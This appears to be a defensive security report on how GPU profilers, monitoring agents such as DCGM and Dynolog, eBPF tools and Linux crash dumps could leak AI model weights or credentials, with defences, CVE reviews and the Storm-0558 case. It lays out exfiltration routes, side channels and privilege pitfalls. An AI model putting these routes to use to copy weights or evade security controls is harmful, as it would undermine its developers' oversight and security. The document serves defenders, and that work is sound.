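Defenders can test whether their version of a profiler saves weights in its output. They can give a small model weights with a recognisable value, run each profiler feature with the company's usual settings, and search the decompressed output for that value, both as text and as raw bytes. The test is quick and worth repeating after an upgrade.

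### What a trace reveals without the weights

A trace can reveal a model's architecture in some detail. Most language models consist of many layers with the same structure, so a similar group of GPU kernels runs for each layer, and anyone with the trace can count the layers by counting these groups. If the trace includes shapes, it also gives the size of each layer. For example, a weight matrix of 16,384 by 65,536 contains about 1.07 billion weights. Adding up the weights in all the matrices gives the size of the model, and the timings suggest how much it costs to run.

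Developers often keep this information secret. In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018) argued that stealing an architecture could have major commercial value and make other attacks on the model easier. They inferred architectures from how a neural network used the CPU's cache, without a GPU profiler. One clue was the number of matrix multiplications.

Still, an architecture is worth much less to a thief than the weights. A competitor who has only the architecture must pay to train the model, because nobody can work out the weights from a list of layer sizes.

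A PyTorch memory snapshot and a full GPU core dump from the same run are most dangerous together, because the snapshot could serve as an index to the raw memory in the dump. It gives the address and size of each block and perhaps the line of code that created it. Engineers investigating a crash might well attach both files to the same bug report. If they need a full dump, they should at least store the snapshot somewhere else.

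### Spying on a neighbour through the counters

Performance counters can reveal something about a model even to someone with no access to its process, a kind of indirect leak that security researchers call a side channel. *Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with a spy program that shared a GPU with its victim and had only ordinary user rights. The spy couldn't read the victim's memory or counters, so it ran several hundred GPU kernels of its own in a row, which kept the caches, memory and arithmetic units busy, and read its own counters after each one. Its counts changed when the victim competed for the same hardware.

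The victim in the neural-network test was a simple training program from a public benchmark suite. The researchers varied its input layer from 64 to 65,536 neurons and took ten samples for each size. They summarised how the spy's counters changed over time, using statistics such as the average and the spread, and trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the layer's size. The best reached a precision of 88.6 percent.

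Naghibijouybari and colleagues describe this as recovering the internal structure of a neural network, but the experiment recovered only one number about one simple program, and the classifier had already been trained on examples of each size. Their results on web browsing are stronger. Using a spy program that read the counters, they could tell which of 200 popular websites a user was visiting, with 93 percent precision.

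None of the experiments extracted a weight, and counters are unlikely to reveal many, because the counts for a dense matrix multiplication depend heavily on the size of the matrix and very little on its values. GPU kernels that skip zeros are an exception, but they would reveal only a rough pattern.

Another obstacle is that such channels are slow. The researchers also tested a covert channel, in which a malicious program deliberately sends data to the spy by either allocating GPU memory or not. The spy monitors the amount of free memory, which doesn't require counters. This channel carried about 4,000 bits per second. At that rate, sending the one-terabyte model would take 63 years, and the attacker would already need a program that can read the weights.

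Later research has mostly extended the attacks to new settings. The same team adapted the website attack to browser windows of any size. Other researchers studied virtual machines, which typically can't read the GPU's counters, and looked for different ways to observe a neighbour.

In the 2026 release notes for Nsight Compute, NVIDIA still warns that other programs on the same GPU can change the measurements, because the tool can't exclude their memory traffic. The spy exploited this same interference, which NVIDIA presents as an accuracy problem. NVIDIA says that programs in separate compute instances of its Multi-Instance GPU feature, which partitions the hardware, don't affect each other's measurements.

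NVIDIA (2018) gave the vulnerability a low severity score of 2.2 out of 10. According to *CVE-2018-6260 Detail*, the record of the flaw kept by the US standards agency NIST, an attacker needs local access to the machine. The low score seems right for the theft of frontier models. A model that occupies eight whole GPUs normally doesn't share them with other users, and a core dump would be a better target for an intruder who can start programs on that server. The side channel matters more for smaller models on GPUs that several customers share.

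### Who may read the counters

Naghibijouybari and colleagues suggested limiting how often programs can take measurements, or how precise the results are. They tested both ideas on the function that reports free GPU memory. Rounding its answers to the nearest 8 MB reduced the precision of the website attack to about 7 percent. They expected similar limits to work for counters but didn't test them. NVIDIA instead restricted who can read the counters. Since early 2019, its drivers have required administrator rights by default, according to NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, a page named after the error message that other users see.

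On Linux, administrators have traditionally given a profiler access without making the user root by granting a capability called `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. This capability covers many unrelated administrative powers and makes a container much easier to break out of. An administrator who grants it to fix a profiling error keeps a minor side channel closed to most users but gives one user something close to control of the machine, which is a greater risk to the weights. Since driver version R565, the much narrower `CAP_PERFMON` has also worked.

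Driver version R610 introduced finer controls, which an administrator can grant to single users or groups:

- `profiler-context` allows profiling within a program's own context.
- `profiler-device` also allows measurements of the whole device.
- `trace-device` allows hardware traces of the whole device.

The first of these is the natural choice for an engineer studying one program. Each permission applies to every GPU the user can already access, so an administrator can't limit it to one GPU on a machine.

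The new system also makes audit mistakes easier. Previously, one driver setting determined whether ordinary users could read the counters. If that setting opens the counters to everyone, it still overrides the new permissions. If it restricts them to administrators, the new permissions can create exceptions that the old status flag doesn't show. An audit script written for earlier drivers could report that only administrators have access when a group of engineers does too. NVIDIA plans to remove the old setting in a future release. Until then, defenders need to check both the setting and the new permissions.

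The counter permission doesn't protect the weights. Without it, Nsight Compute's command-line version can still collect some measurements of individual instructions, and the tool's libraries still run inside the process that holds the weights. Protecting the weights from a profiler requires controlling how that process starts and which code it loads.

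## Monitoring agents on GPU servers

Unlike a debugger or profiler, which engineers start when they need it, a monitoring agent starts with the server and keeps running. It regularly reports the server's health and load to a central system. These reports are mostly numbers, such as temperatures and error counts, and contain no weights. But some agents run as root, can open every GPU on the server and have a network connection, so an intruder who took one over could use that access to try to copy weights off the server.

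Large clusters are hard to run without monitoring agents. GPUs overheat, develop memory faults and sometimes stop responding, and nobody can log in to thousands of servers to check. One slow GPU can also hold up a training job that runs on all the others. According to Meta's *AI Observability* (2023), the company ran tens of thousands of jobs a day and had far fewer performance experts than machine-learning engineers. Data from its agents helped those experts decide where to look.

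### DCGM and its exporter

NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) collects health data from NVIDIA GPUs, and other agents, including Meta's, build on it. Its main program, the host engine, normally runs as a system service, and NVIDIA's *Install DCGM* tells operators to start it at boot. The host engine monitors temperature, power, memory errors and the links between GPUs. In an example from NVIDIA's *Feature Overview*, a warning appears when a GPU's connection to the server resends data more than eight times in a minute. DCGM can also record each job's running time, energy use and peak memory use.

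Stalled jobs are harder to spot. NVIDIA counts part of a GPU as active even if its threads are only waiting for data, so a stuck GPU can look busy. Tensor cores do most of a neural network's matrix multiplications, so their activity is a better clue. If it falls to zero during a training run and stays there, something has probably gone wrong. The measurement comes from the performance counters, and NVIDIA tells operators to start the host engine with superuser privileges to collect it.

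DCGM's documented functions return measurements and settings, not the contents of device memory. Some can also limit a GPU's power, restrict how many processes use it, or reset it after a serious memory error. NVIDIA's own cluster health monitor connects to DCGM's host engine over the network by default, so a firewall should limit which machines can reach the host engine. DCGM's hardware tests can leave an encrypted log that only NVIDIA can read. A company can't inspect the log's contents before sending it to NVIDIA, but it can check that the file is small.

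A separate program, DCGM Exporter, passes selected measurements to Prometheus, an open-source monitoring system. NVIDIA's *Install DCGM Exporter* recommends one exporter per GPU server. NVIDIA's example command gives the exporter's container access to every GPU and grants it `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, a broad capability that administrators sometimes also grant to profilers. NVIDIA advises operators to review these privileges before using the command in production. Chainguard's *dcgm-exporter*, the software company's copy of NVIDIA's configuration for the Kubernetes cluster manager, also runs the exporter as root and leaves encryption off by default.

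A host engine that runs as root directly on the server puts the weights at the most risk, because root can attach a debugger to the model's process. The exporter has less power inside its container. Chainguard's version removes every capability except `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` and hides the server's other processes. Access to the GPU devices doesn't by itself let the exporter read another program's context. An intruder would have to break out of the container to reach the weights, although `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` makes that easier.

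The exporter also doesn't need to open outbound connections to deliver its readings, because it only responds to requests from Prometheus. Kubernetes normally allows outbound connections unless an operator adds a rule against them. Blocking them has little downside and leaves an intruder with one fewer way to send out weights.

The readings can be sensitive. Meta estimates how much computation its GPUs perform by multiplying the activity of each type of arithmetic unit by that unit's top speed. A more exact method gave results less than 10 percent higher. Someone with the readings from a whole training run could therefore make a good estimate of the computation used to train the model, a figure many developers keep secret.

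DCGM can also help defenders notice a profiler. Its profiling measurements conflict with NVIDIA's Nsight tools because both need the same hardware, so NVIDIA recommends pausing the measurements while engineers use Nsight. DCGM publishes blank values during a pause. In *Issue with GPU Metrics Collection for NVIDIA A100 on Nsight Systems*, a 2024 thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user with this conflict was advised to disable DCGM first. If the profiling readings suddenly stop on a production inference node and nobody has approved a profiling session, the security team should find out why.

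### Dynolog and remote profiling

Meta (2022) announced Dynolog as an open-source agent that combines continuous monitoring with profiling on request. With one command, an engineer can trace hundreds of GPUs at the same time. By 2023 Dynolog ran on all of Meta's servers. PyTorch (2022) described how a request travels through Meta's profiling system:

1. An engineer asks for a profile of a training job through an internal portal.
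2. A central service sends the request to every GPU server running that job.
3. The monitoring agent on each server passes it to a tracer inside the PyTorch program.
4. The system collects one trace per GPU and uploads the traces to shared storage.

PyTorch's *Automated trace collection and analysis* (2023) explained that engineers can collect traces with Dynolog without changing their training code. The traces don't normally contain weight values. Dynolog doesn't need to read the model's memory because the tracer already runs in the process that holds the weights. Most of Dynolog's features work without root. If it runs without root, an intruder who takes it over gains less than one who takes over a host engine running as root.

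Dynolog's remote controls need more care. According to its instructions, the agent listens for requests on port 1778 by default. They show how to query it from another machine but don't mention a password or certificate. Whoever requests a trace also chooses the path of the output file. The version in MindStudio, Huawei's toolkit for its AI chips, requires a certificate setting, but one permitted value turns verification off.

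Dynolog can trace a PyTorch program only if the operator starts the agent with `--enable_ipc_monitor` and the program starts with the environment variable `KINETO_USE_DAEMON`. A cluster can reject that variable in any job that nobody should profile remotely.

Someone could also steal the weights through trace uploads. Meta collected tens of thousands of GPU traces a day in 2023. If each were 100 MB, 10,000 traces would total 1 TB, the size of the example model. A company with that much ordinary traffic would struggle to notice stolen weights from volume alone. It would need to check that the files are traces and limit how much each server can upload.

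### Profilers built on eBPF

eBPF is a Linux feature for running small programs inside the operating-system kernel. Before Linux runs such a program, a verifier checks that it won't crash the system and will eventually finish. Meta's Strobelight uses eBPF for many of its profilers. It runs on all of the company's servers and can start a profile on a schedule, on request or after an event such as a program running out of memory.

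One of these profilers, Gpusnoop, looks for memory leaks on GPUs. It records when a program requests device memory from CUDA and when it releases it, along with the size and address of the memory and the functions that led to the request. Any memory the program hasn't released by the end may be a leak. Gpusnoop uses eBPF, needs no changes to the program and slows it down very little, which makes eBPF attractive for continuous profiling.

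The verifier protects the operating system's stability, not the secrecy of data. CUDA writes the address of a new allocation into the program's host memory, so the Gpusnoop profiler has to read that memory to find it. An altered profiler with the same rights could read other host memory, including weights on their way to the GPU. It couldn't read GPU-only allocations this way, though an intruder with root could read them with a debugger.

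An eBPF profiler can also attach to a running inference server, which Nsight Compute usually can't do without restarting it. Since version 5.8, Linux has had two narrower capabilities, `CAP_BPF` and `CAP_PERFMON`, for loading tracing programs, so the agent may not need full root. These capabilities reduce what an intruder could change on the server, but they still allow a tracing program to read other processes' host memory.

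Meta also lists "memory snapshots" among the data that Strobelight collects, without specifying whether they include the contents of memory. PyTorch's memory snapshots don't, but Strobelight's might, so the test with recognisable weight values is worth running on Strobelight too.

### Vulnerabilities in DCGM

Three published flaws show how a monitoring agent can fail. MITRE's *CVE-2021-34398* (2021) contains NVIDIA's description of a flaw in DCGM's diagnostic module. Vulners' *CVE-2023-0208* describes a memory error in the host engine, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) covers a flaw in the exporter.

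| Flaw | Who could exploit it | Rated effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic module, 2021 | Any user on the server | Total loss of confidentiality and integrity; denial of service | 7.8 |
| Host engine, 2023 | A user on the server | Data tampering and denial of service; no loss of confidentiality | 7.1 |
| Exporter, 2026 | Anyone who can reach it over the network | Denial of service; minor loss of confidentiality | 8.2 |

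The 2021 flaw is the most serious for model weights, even though its score isn't the highest. Any user could make the DCGM server, which NVIDIA said was "usually running as root", load a library of their choice. An employee with an ordinary account could thus have gained the ability to read another user's model. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in DCGM 2.2.9.

The exporter's flaw is in web pages that engineers use to profile the exporter itself, not the model. Anyone who could connect to these pages could exhaust the server's resources by sending many requests at once, without logging in. CERT.UG's *NVIDIA DCGM Exporter*, from Uganda's computer emergency team, warns that such an attack disrupts monitoring and alerts and could destabilise the server. That might help an intruder who is copying weights by some other route. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) recorded no known exploitation.

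Sources disagree about which version of dcgm-exporter fixes the vulnerability. According to the release notes in NewReleases' *github NVIDIA/dcgm-exporter 4.5.3-4.8.2*, version 4.8.2 turned the profiling pages off by default. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) names 4.8.2 as a patched release but also lists it as affected, as does NixOS's *NIXPKGS-2026-2306*. Perhaps 4.8.2 is vulnerable only with the pages on. Operators can avoid this uncertainty by installing a later version, such as 4.8.4, and leaving the profiling pages off.

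### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to give the agent fewer privileges. Chainguard publishes a version of the exporter that works without `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. It still reports temperature, errors and memory use, but not the measurements that depend on performance counters. Operators lose the tensor-core readings that help them spot stalled jobs, and companies like Meta would lose their running estimate of computation. Opening the counters to all users would restore these readings but also reopen the side channel that NVIDIA restricted in 2019.

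Another option is to keep the privileged host engine on the server and connect an unprivileged exporter to it through a local socket. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the exporter's web pages would then not immediately control a privileged process. This setup adds a second service to maintain. The exporter's DCGM library must be at least as new as the host engine, and NVIDIA supports only the version pairs it has tested.

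Operators can also limit the fields that leave the server to a fixed list. NVIDIA's exporter reads this list from a file, and a custom list in its Kubernetes configuration replaces the standard one. The exporter reloads the file when it changes, so operators should make it read-only. They should also restrict the labels attached to the readings. If an operator turns on Kubernetes labels without a filter, the exporter includes all of them, and some may contain project names. Apple applies a similar idea to the audited logs on its inference servers. A strict list may leave out a reading that engineers need during an unusual fault, and adding it then takes time. An intruder who controls the exporter can also ignore the file.

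For that reason, it helps to enforce the limits outside the agent. A one-way collector receives readings from the servers but cannot send anything back. The strictest form uses a data diode, a hardware link that carries data in only one direction. A diode would stop outsiders from sending commands to Dynolog or the host engine, but it would also stop engineers from profiling remotely. Prometheus could no longer request readings across the link, so a relay on the servers' side would have to fetch and forward them. The receiver couldn't request lost readings again.

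A one-way link out of the server can still carry stolen weights, so the relay should forward only numbers from the approved list, at a fixed rate. If it sends 100 eight-byte readings for each of eight GPUs every 30 seconds, the total is about 18 MB a day, or 550 MB a month, which is within the 1 GB quota that RAND suggests for a researcher. At that rate, an intruder who replaced every reading with pieces of the model would need almost 150 years to send 1 TB from one server.

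However, the same agent usually runs on every server. If 1,000 servers held the model and each sent a different piece, the theft would take 54 days. Rounding each reading to two bytes would extend this to about seven months but make the readings less precise. The receiver could also reject impossible values, such as a GPU temperature of a million degrees, and raise an alarm.

Servers can refuse to run an agent without a valid digital signature, which shows that an approved publisher released the program and nobody has altered it since. Chainguard's configuration does something similar when it identifies the exporter's container image by cryptographic hash, whereas NVIDIA's example uses the label `latest`, which points to a different image after each release. NVIDIA also publishes a list of the software components in each image, which helps security teams review the image.

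Signing only DCGM's main program wouldn't have stopped the 2021 attack, because the attacker loaded a library into a genuine DCGM server that was already running. The server would also have to check every library. Each update would then need a review and a new approval, which can delay urgent fixes. Such delays happen even without signatures. When NixOS, a Linux distribution, published its notice about the 2026 flaw, its own packages still contained version 4.4.0 of the exporter.

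## Host crash reports and the Storm-0558 theft at Microsoft

Operating systems can save a crashed program's memory to a file called a crash dump. These dumps contain host memory rather than GPU memory, so they often don't include the weights. But many Linux servers write them by default, and some contain a copy of the weights or a credential that gives access to them. The best-known theft linked to a crash dump happened at Microsoft, although the company later admitted that it had never found the dump.

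### The stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into email accounts at 22 organisations and about 500 personal accounts. The group took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel called the Cyber Safety Review Board, links the group to China. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that show a user has logged in. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw meant it also worked for business accounts.

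Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), published that September, gave this account of how the key got out:

1. In April 2021, a consumer signing system crashed and produced a dump of the crashed process.
2. Microsoft's software should have removed sensitive information from the dump, but a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of events, allowed the key to remain.
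3. Microsoft's systems failed to detect the key in the dump.
4. Staff believed the dump was safe and moved it from an isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which was connected to the internet.
5. A scan for credentials missed the key there as well.
6. Storm-0558 took over the account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment.

Microsoft hadn't kept logs long enough to have a record of the group copying the dump, but called this "the most probable mechanism" for the theft. A spokesperson said malware had stolen the engineer's login token, according to TechTarget's *How Storm-0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft*.

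### The correction

Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November 2023 that, soon after publishing its account, it had realised the account was inaccurate. It didn't correct the account publicly until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. In an addendum, Microsoft said it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It also said the race condition affected only whether the dump could leave the secure signing environment, not whether the key could be in the dump. Microsoft had originally described moving the dump as consistent with its standard debugging process, but clarified that it had meant only that nothing prohibited the move at the time.

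The Board's report, released in April 2024, concluded that Microsoft had no evidence or logs showing that the key was in a crash dump or that anyone had taken it from one. Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses, including ones involving an insider and a quantum computer, and still didn't know how Storm-0558 had obtained the key.

Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that the key left the signing environment through operational errors and that Storm-0558 found it in the debugging environment, but the evidence is circumstantial. The group broke into the corporate network between April and August 2021 and looked for documents about Microsoft's identity systems. It used the account of an engineer who had joined through an acquisition and whose device was probably already compromised. Microsoft knows of no other intrusion by the group into its network before 2023, but it has no direct evidence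 that the 2021 and 2023 intrusions are connected. The case therefore can't serve as an example of a secret stolen from a crash dump, although early news reports presented it as one.

The case is still a useful example of how crash dumps can leave a secure network. In 2021 Microsoft's rules didn't stop a dump from leaving the isolated network that held some of its most valuable keys, and its investigation found limitations in the scanners that might have caught a mistake. The logs that could have shown whether the key was stolen from a dump were gone when investigators needed them, 26 months after the crash. To answer the same question about its weights, a company would have to record every dump when the server creates it, log who moves or opens it, and keep those logs for years. Microsoft now prohibits staff from taking dumps out of production, a rule that is simpler to enforce than one that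 depends on what each dump contains.

### Where Linux writes crash reports

When a program crashes on Linux, the kernel can create a core dump and pass it to a handler. Oracle explains that a system setting specifies the handler. If the setting contains only a file name, the kernel writes the dump itself. A separate tool, kdump, handles crashes of the whole system.

| Tool | What it saves | Usual location | Who can normally read it |
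|---|---|---|---|
| Linux without a handler | One program's host memory | The program's working directory | Root and the program's user |
| systemd-coredump | One program's host memory, compressed | `/var/lib/systemd/coredump` | Root, and often the program's user |
| Apport | A report with logs and often a core dump | `/var/crash` | Root and the program's user |
| kdump | The whole system's host memory, usually filtered | `/var/crash` or another server | Root |

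systemd-coredump is the default handler on Fedora and on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and 10, according to Qualys (2025), a security company. Qualys says that only root can read its dumps by default. That is not quite the whole story, because systemd-coredump can add a permission that lets users read dumps of their own programs, as a message on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2025) describes. If several engineers run jobs through one shared account, each of them may be able to read the others' dumps.

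systemd-coredump also affects containers. A GPU core dump saved inside a container normally disappears with it, but by default a host core dump from a container goes to the host's own directory, according to the manual page *coredump.conf(5)*. Deleting the container doesn't delete that copy. An operator can instead configure a container to process its own dumps.

By default, systemd-coredump limits each saved dump to 32 GB on a 64-bit server. That is too small for a whole one-terabyte model, but it isn't a safe limit. If eight processes each held an eighth of the model in host memory and all of them crashed, their dumps could together contain up to 256 GB of weights, well above the 100 GB that RAND's advice on effective size implies for this model. A separate limit on total disk use is at most 4 GB by default, but systemd-coredump enforces it by removing old dumps, and usage can exceed it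 while new ones are being processed. The system deletes any remaining dumps after a few days.

Even when an operator sets `Storage=none`, systemd-coredump writes a temporary copy of the dump to disk so that it can extract the stack trace. To prevent this, the operator must also set `ProcessSizeMax=0`, which leaves only a log entry.

Even the log entry for a crash can be sensitive. According to *systemd-coredump(8)*, systemd-coredump copies the program's command line and environment variables into the system journal. Engineers often pass passwords and access tokens to programs in environment variables, so a crash can log a credential for the storage system that holds the weights. Many companies forward their logs to a central server that many people can search.

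Apport, Ubuntu's crash handler, comes installed on Ubuntu Server. According to Stratascale, another security company, it gathers stack traces, log files and package information into a report, and can send reports to bug trackers. Apport normally doesn't create a full report for programs that didn't come from an Ubuntu package, including most inference engines, but it may still save an ordinary core dump. An operator should check for both full reports and core dumps, and turn off automatic submission on any server that has held weights.

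kdump keeps a second, small operating-system kernel in reserved memory. If the main one crashes, the second starts and saves what was in host memory. Operators can have it send the dump straight to another server. The usual filter leaves out the memory of ordinary programs and cached files, because engineers investigating a system crash mostly need the operating system's own data. Without the filter, a server with 2 TB of host memory could produce a dump of almost 2 TB.

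### Flaws in the crash handlers

The permissions in the table have failed several times. Before December 2022, systemd-coredump let users read dumps of privileged programs they had run, which could expose the system's password file, according to Openwall.

In May 2025, Qualys disclosed two more flaws, CVE-2025-5054 in Apport and CVE-2025-4598 in systemd-coredump. Either could let someone with an account on the server read the core dump of a SUID program, which runs with its owner's rights (often root's) no matter who starts it. Qualys demonstrated that an attacker could obtain password hashes, the scrambled form in which Linux stores passwords. *Apport local information disclosure vulnerability fixes available* (Galland, 2025), an article from Ubuntu's publisher Canonical, gave the severity as 4.7 out of 10 and called the real-world impact limited.

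An inference server doesn't normally run as a SUID program, so these flaws wouldn't have exposed its weights directly. But an attacker who used them to get an administrator's password hash, and worked out the password from it, might have gained root access and read every dump on the machine.

Updates fix both flaws, and Linux now lets crash handlers check that they are examining the process that crashed. Operators who can't update can turn off core dumps for SUID programs, but Galland notes that this makes crashes in those programs harder to investigate. Ubuntu's first update to Apport accidentally stopped core dumps inside containers, which Ubuntu's *USN-7545-2* (2025) corrected in June. Tenable's *CVE-2025-4598* lists Red Hat advisories from 2026 among its references, so some systems may have received their fixes late.

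Researchers have since found other flaws in Apport. According to *CVE-2025-5467 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, Apport could give crash files the wrong group ownership. Stratascale reported that this let other members of a user's group read the files. This flaw is arguably more worrying for model weights than the SUID flaws, because it affected reports from ordinary programs and colleagues often share a group.

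A 2026 flaw in Apport let an attacker craft a crash report that overwrote files on an engineer's computer when the engineer unpacked it, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-77113 Detail*. Canonical fixed the flaw in versions 2.36.0, 2.34.2 and 2.28.4. A company that analyses its dumps on an isolated machine should therefore keep that machine's software up to date and treat dumps from a compromised server as potentially malicious.

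### When host memory holds weights

Weights pass through host memory while a server loads them, and they often stay there afterwards. Whether a crash dump includes them depends on how the program stores them.

Some programs load model weights by reading the whole file into ordinary memory before copying it to the GPU. Others map the file, so that Linux fetches each part when the program needs it. Loading a large model can take several minutes, and crashes are common during start-up because configuration mistakes tend to surface then.

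The page-locked staging buffers that carry weights to the GPU are usually much smaller than the model, but a program may keep them for reuse with the last piece of the weights still inside.

**Offloading.** If a model is too large for the available GPUs, the server can keep some of its weights in host memory and copy them to the GPUs when needed. Some inference engines move all the weights to host memory while idle so that another job can use the GPU. Training programs may offload the higher-precision copy of the weights with the optimizer state, or copy the weights to host memory each time they save a checkpoint.

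Linux caches recently read files in spare host memory. On a server with 2 TB of memory, a whole 1 TB model could remain in the cache for days after loading, even if the program has released its own copy.

By default, a process dump includes all of a program's anonymous memory (memory not backed by a file), unless something limits the dump's size. Kawai's Linux documentation describes a filter that lets engineers choose which types of memory to include, such as shared memory and mapped files. The table shows what to expect from the usual settings.

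| Location of the weights | In a process core dump? | In a filtered kdump file? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory, during loading or offloading | Yes | No |
| A mapped weights file | No | No |
| Page-locked staging buffers | Depends on the driver | Possibly |
| The file cache | No | No |
| A GPU-only allocation | No | No |

Page-locked buffers are the least certain case. If a program locks memory it already has, Linux treats that memory like any other anonymous memory. If the program instead asks the GPU driver for a new buffer, the driver may mark that buffer for exclusion from process dumps. But kdump's filter may not classify driver-allocated memory as program memory, so it could leave the buffer in the system dump. Defenders can find out by repeating the test with recognisable weight values, this time crashing the program deliberately.

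The safest fix is to keep the weights out of the dump. Linux lets a program exclude a range of its memory from core dumps, an option created partly for virtual-machine software, whose dumps could otherwise contain everything in a virtual machine's memory. A program that offloads weights can mark those buffers for exclusion, and engineers would still get the stack trace and the program's other data. However, a library may make its own copy of the weights without marking it, so the exclusion needs testing whenever the loading code changes.

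### Mapped and shared GPU memory

Programs can map parts of a GPU's memory into their own address space so that the CPU can read them directly, but an ordinary process dump should leave these parts out. The Linux source code, as reworked in a change titled *coredump*, skips memory that belongs to input/output devices and any memory explicitly marked for exclusion. GPU drivers normally map device memory so that dumps skip it, but an operator should confirm this for the driver in use.

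The distinction is less clear on machines where the CPU and GPU share memory. On NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, for example, a fast coherent link connects the two, and the GPU can use memory that a program allocated in the ordinary way. Linux may move that memory to the GPU while still treating it as the program's own. A process dump would then probably include it, even if the data was on the GPU when the program crashed.

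AMD's MI300A goes further and gives the CPU and GPU a single pool of physical memory, so the distinction between host and device memory barely applies. Whether a dump includes the weights depends on how the program allocated the memory and whether Linux includes that kind of allocation in its dumps.

kdump raises a similar question because a coherent system can present GPU memory to Linux as additional system memory. The usual filter should remove weights that it recognises as program data, but an unfiltered dump might contain them. A company that moves from conventional GPU servers to coherent ones should therefore repeat its tests. A crash setting that was harmless on the old machines could copy the model on the new ones.

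### Searching dumps for keys and weights

A private signing key typically takes up about 2 KB. The one-terabyte model is 500 million times larger, so its transfer out of the network is far easier to notice. At 10 gigabits a second, that transfer would take at least 13 minutes, whereas the key would fit in a short email.

The credential scanners that companies already use are built to find keys. They look for recognisable formats, such as the text that marks the start of a private key, or for short strings that look random. Weights in memory are long runs of numbers without such markers, and some scanners skip large binary files. A clean result from a credential scanner therefore doesn't show that a crash dump is free of weights.

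A company could build a scanner for its own model by taking a 64-byte sample from every 100 MB of the weights. For the one-terabyte model, that comes to 10,000 samples totalling 640 KB, too little to be useful to a thief. A dump of one GPU's 125 GB should contain about 1,250 of these samples, and finding even a few would be strong evidence that the dump contains weights. At 1 GB a second, the search would take about two minutes.

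The samples must match the format the server uses in memory, because converting the weights to lower precision changes their bytes. The scan must also run before the handler compresses the dump, or decompress the dump first. The scan would catch accidents, such as an engineer attaching the wrong file to a bug report, but a thief could avoid it by encrypting the copy.

A credential scan is still worth running on small dumps. An inference server may hold the key that decrypts the weights file or the token that lets it download the weights from storage. A dump of a few megabytes can contain either one, pass every size limit and let an attacker obtain the whole model. Removing such secrets from a dump is hard because the software must find every copy that a program or library has left. Giving the server credentials that expire soon after loading is safer, because any left in an old dump will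 no longer work. Microsoft had planned to retire its 2016 signing key in March 2021, the month before the crash, but the key still worked when Storm-0558 used it two years later.

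## What engineers need these tools for on training clusters

The case for keeping debuggers, profilers and core dumps is strongest on training clusters. Thousands of GPUs work on a single job, one broken GPU can stop all the others, and engineers keep changing the code during the months the job runs. Judging by published failure records, engineers seem to solve most of these problems without looking at any weights. The exceptions are rare but slow to diagnose, so a complete ban would do the most harm in those cases.

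### How often training fails

The GPUs in a large training job exchange results at every step, so if one fails, the whole job may have to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and optimizer state. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, about one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected. Even so, Meta kept training productive more than 90 percent of the time.

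*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, the system ByteDance uses to detect failures and restart jobs. The company recorded about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. CUDA errors made up 36 percent of the incidents, and overloaded CPUs or a shortage of host memory another 21 percent. In 17 percent, engineers stopped the job to change the code or data, and in 10 percent the job hung. NaN ("not a number") values, which result from invalid calculations such as zero divided by zero, were involved in 0.3 percent. One three-month job on 9,600 GPUs was productive for up to 97 percent of the time.

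The most detailed recent figures come from Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which classifies 678 unexpected interruptions to a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in GPU memory caused 23 percent, drives and other devices on the server's PCIe connections 18 percent, communication timeouts 9 percent, and faulty GPU computation and software bugs 7 percent each. The job lost 3 to 5 percent of its training time.

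Larger clusters fail more often. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, while *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of 30 minutes for that size. If each restart takes 10 minutes, as it did in Meta's experiments, a failure every 18 minutes leaves 44 percent of the time for training. Meta's remedy is to let unaffected groups of GPUs keep training while one group recovers, which raises that share to 80 percent.

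Silent data corruption, in which hardware produces wrong results without any error message, is the hardest kind of hardware fault to find. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta blamed it for six of the interruptions to Llama 3 training, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during Gemini training.

### The summation bug in GPT-4.5

Software can cause equally obscure faults. In 2025, members of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team discussed the model's training in a video. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, which contains notes and quotations from the video, describes a bug that caused several apparently unrelated problems. Some of the crashes happened as rarely as once in a thousand training steps, which would have made them easy to dismiss.

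The team voted on the most likely cause, and the correct explanation, a bug in PyTorch's sum function, got the fewest votes. An engineer found the bug by reading the code and noticing an unusual path that most PyTorch users would never trigger but OpenAI's program did. Once the team fixed it, the other problems disappeared too.

According to a summary by Timewell, the function accessed memory incorrectly only with certain distributions of data. *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025) also attributes the illegal accesses to rare patterns in the data. The team therefore needed realistic numbers to reproduce the fault, but found it in the source code, not in the weights. None of these accounts mentions a core dump. A lightweight one might have helped by identifying the GPU kernel that failed, as one did for vLLM's developers.

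### What solved the failures

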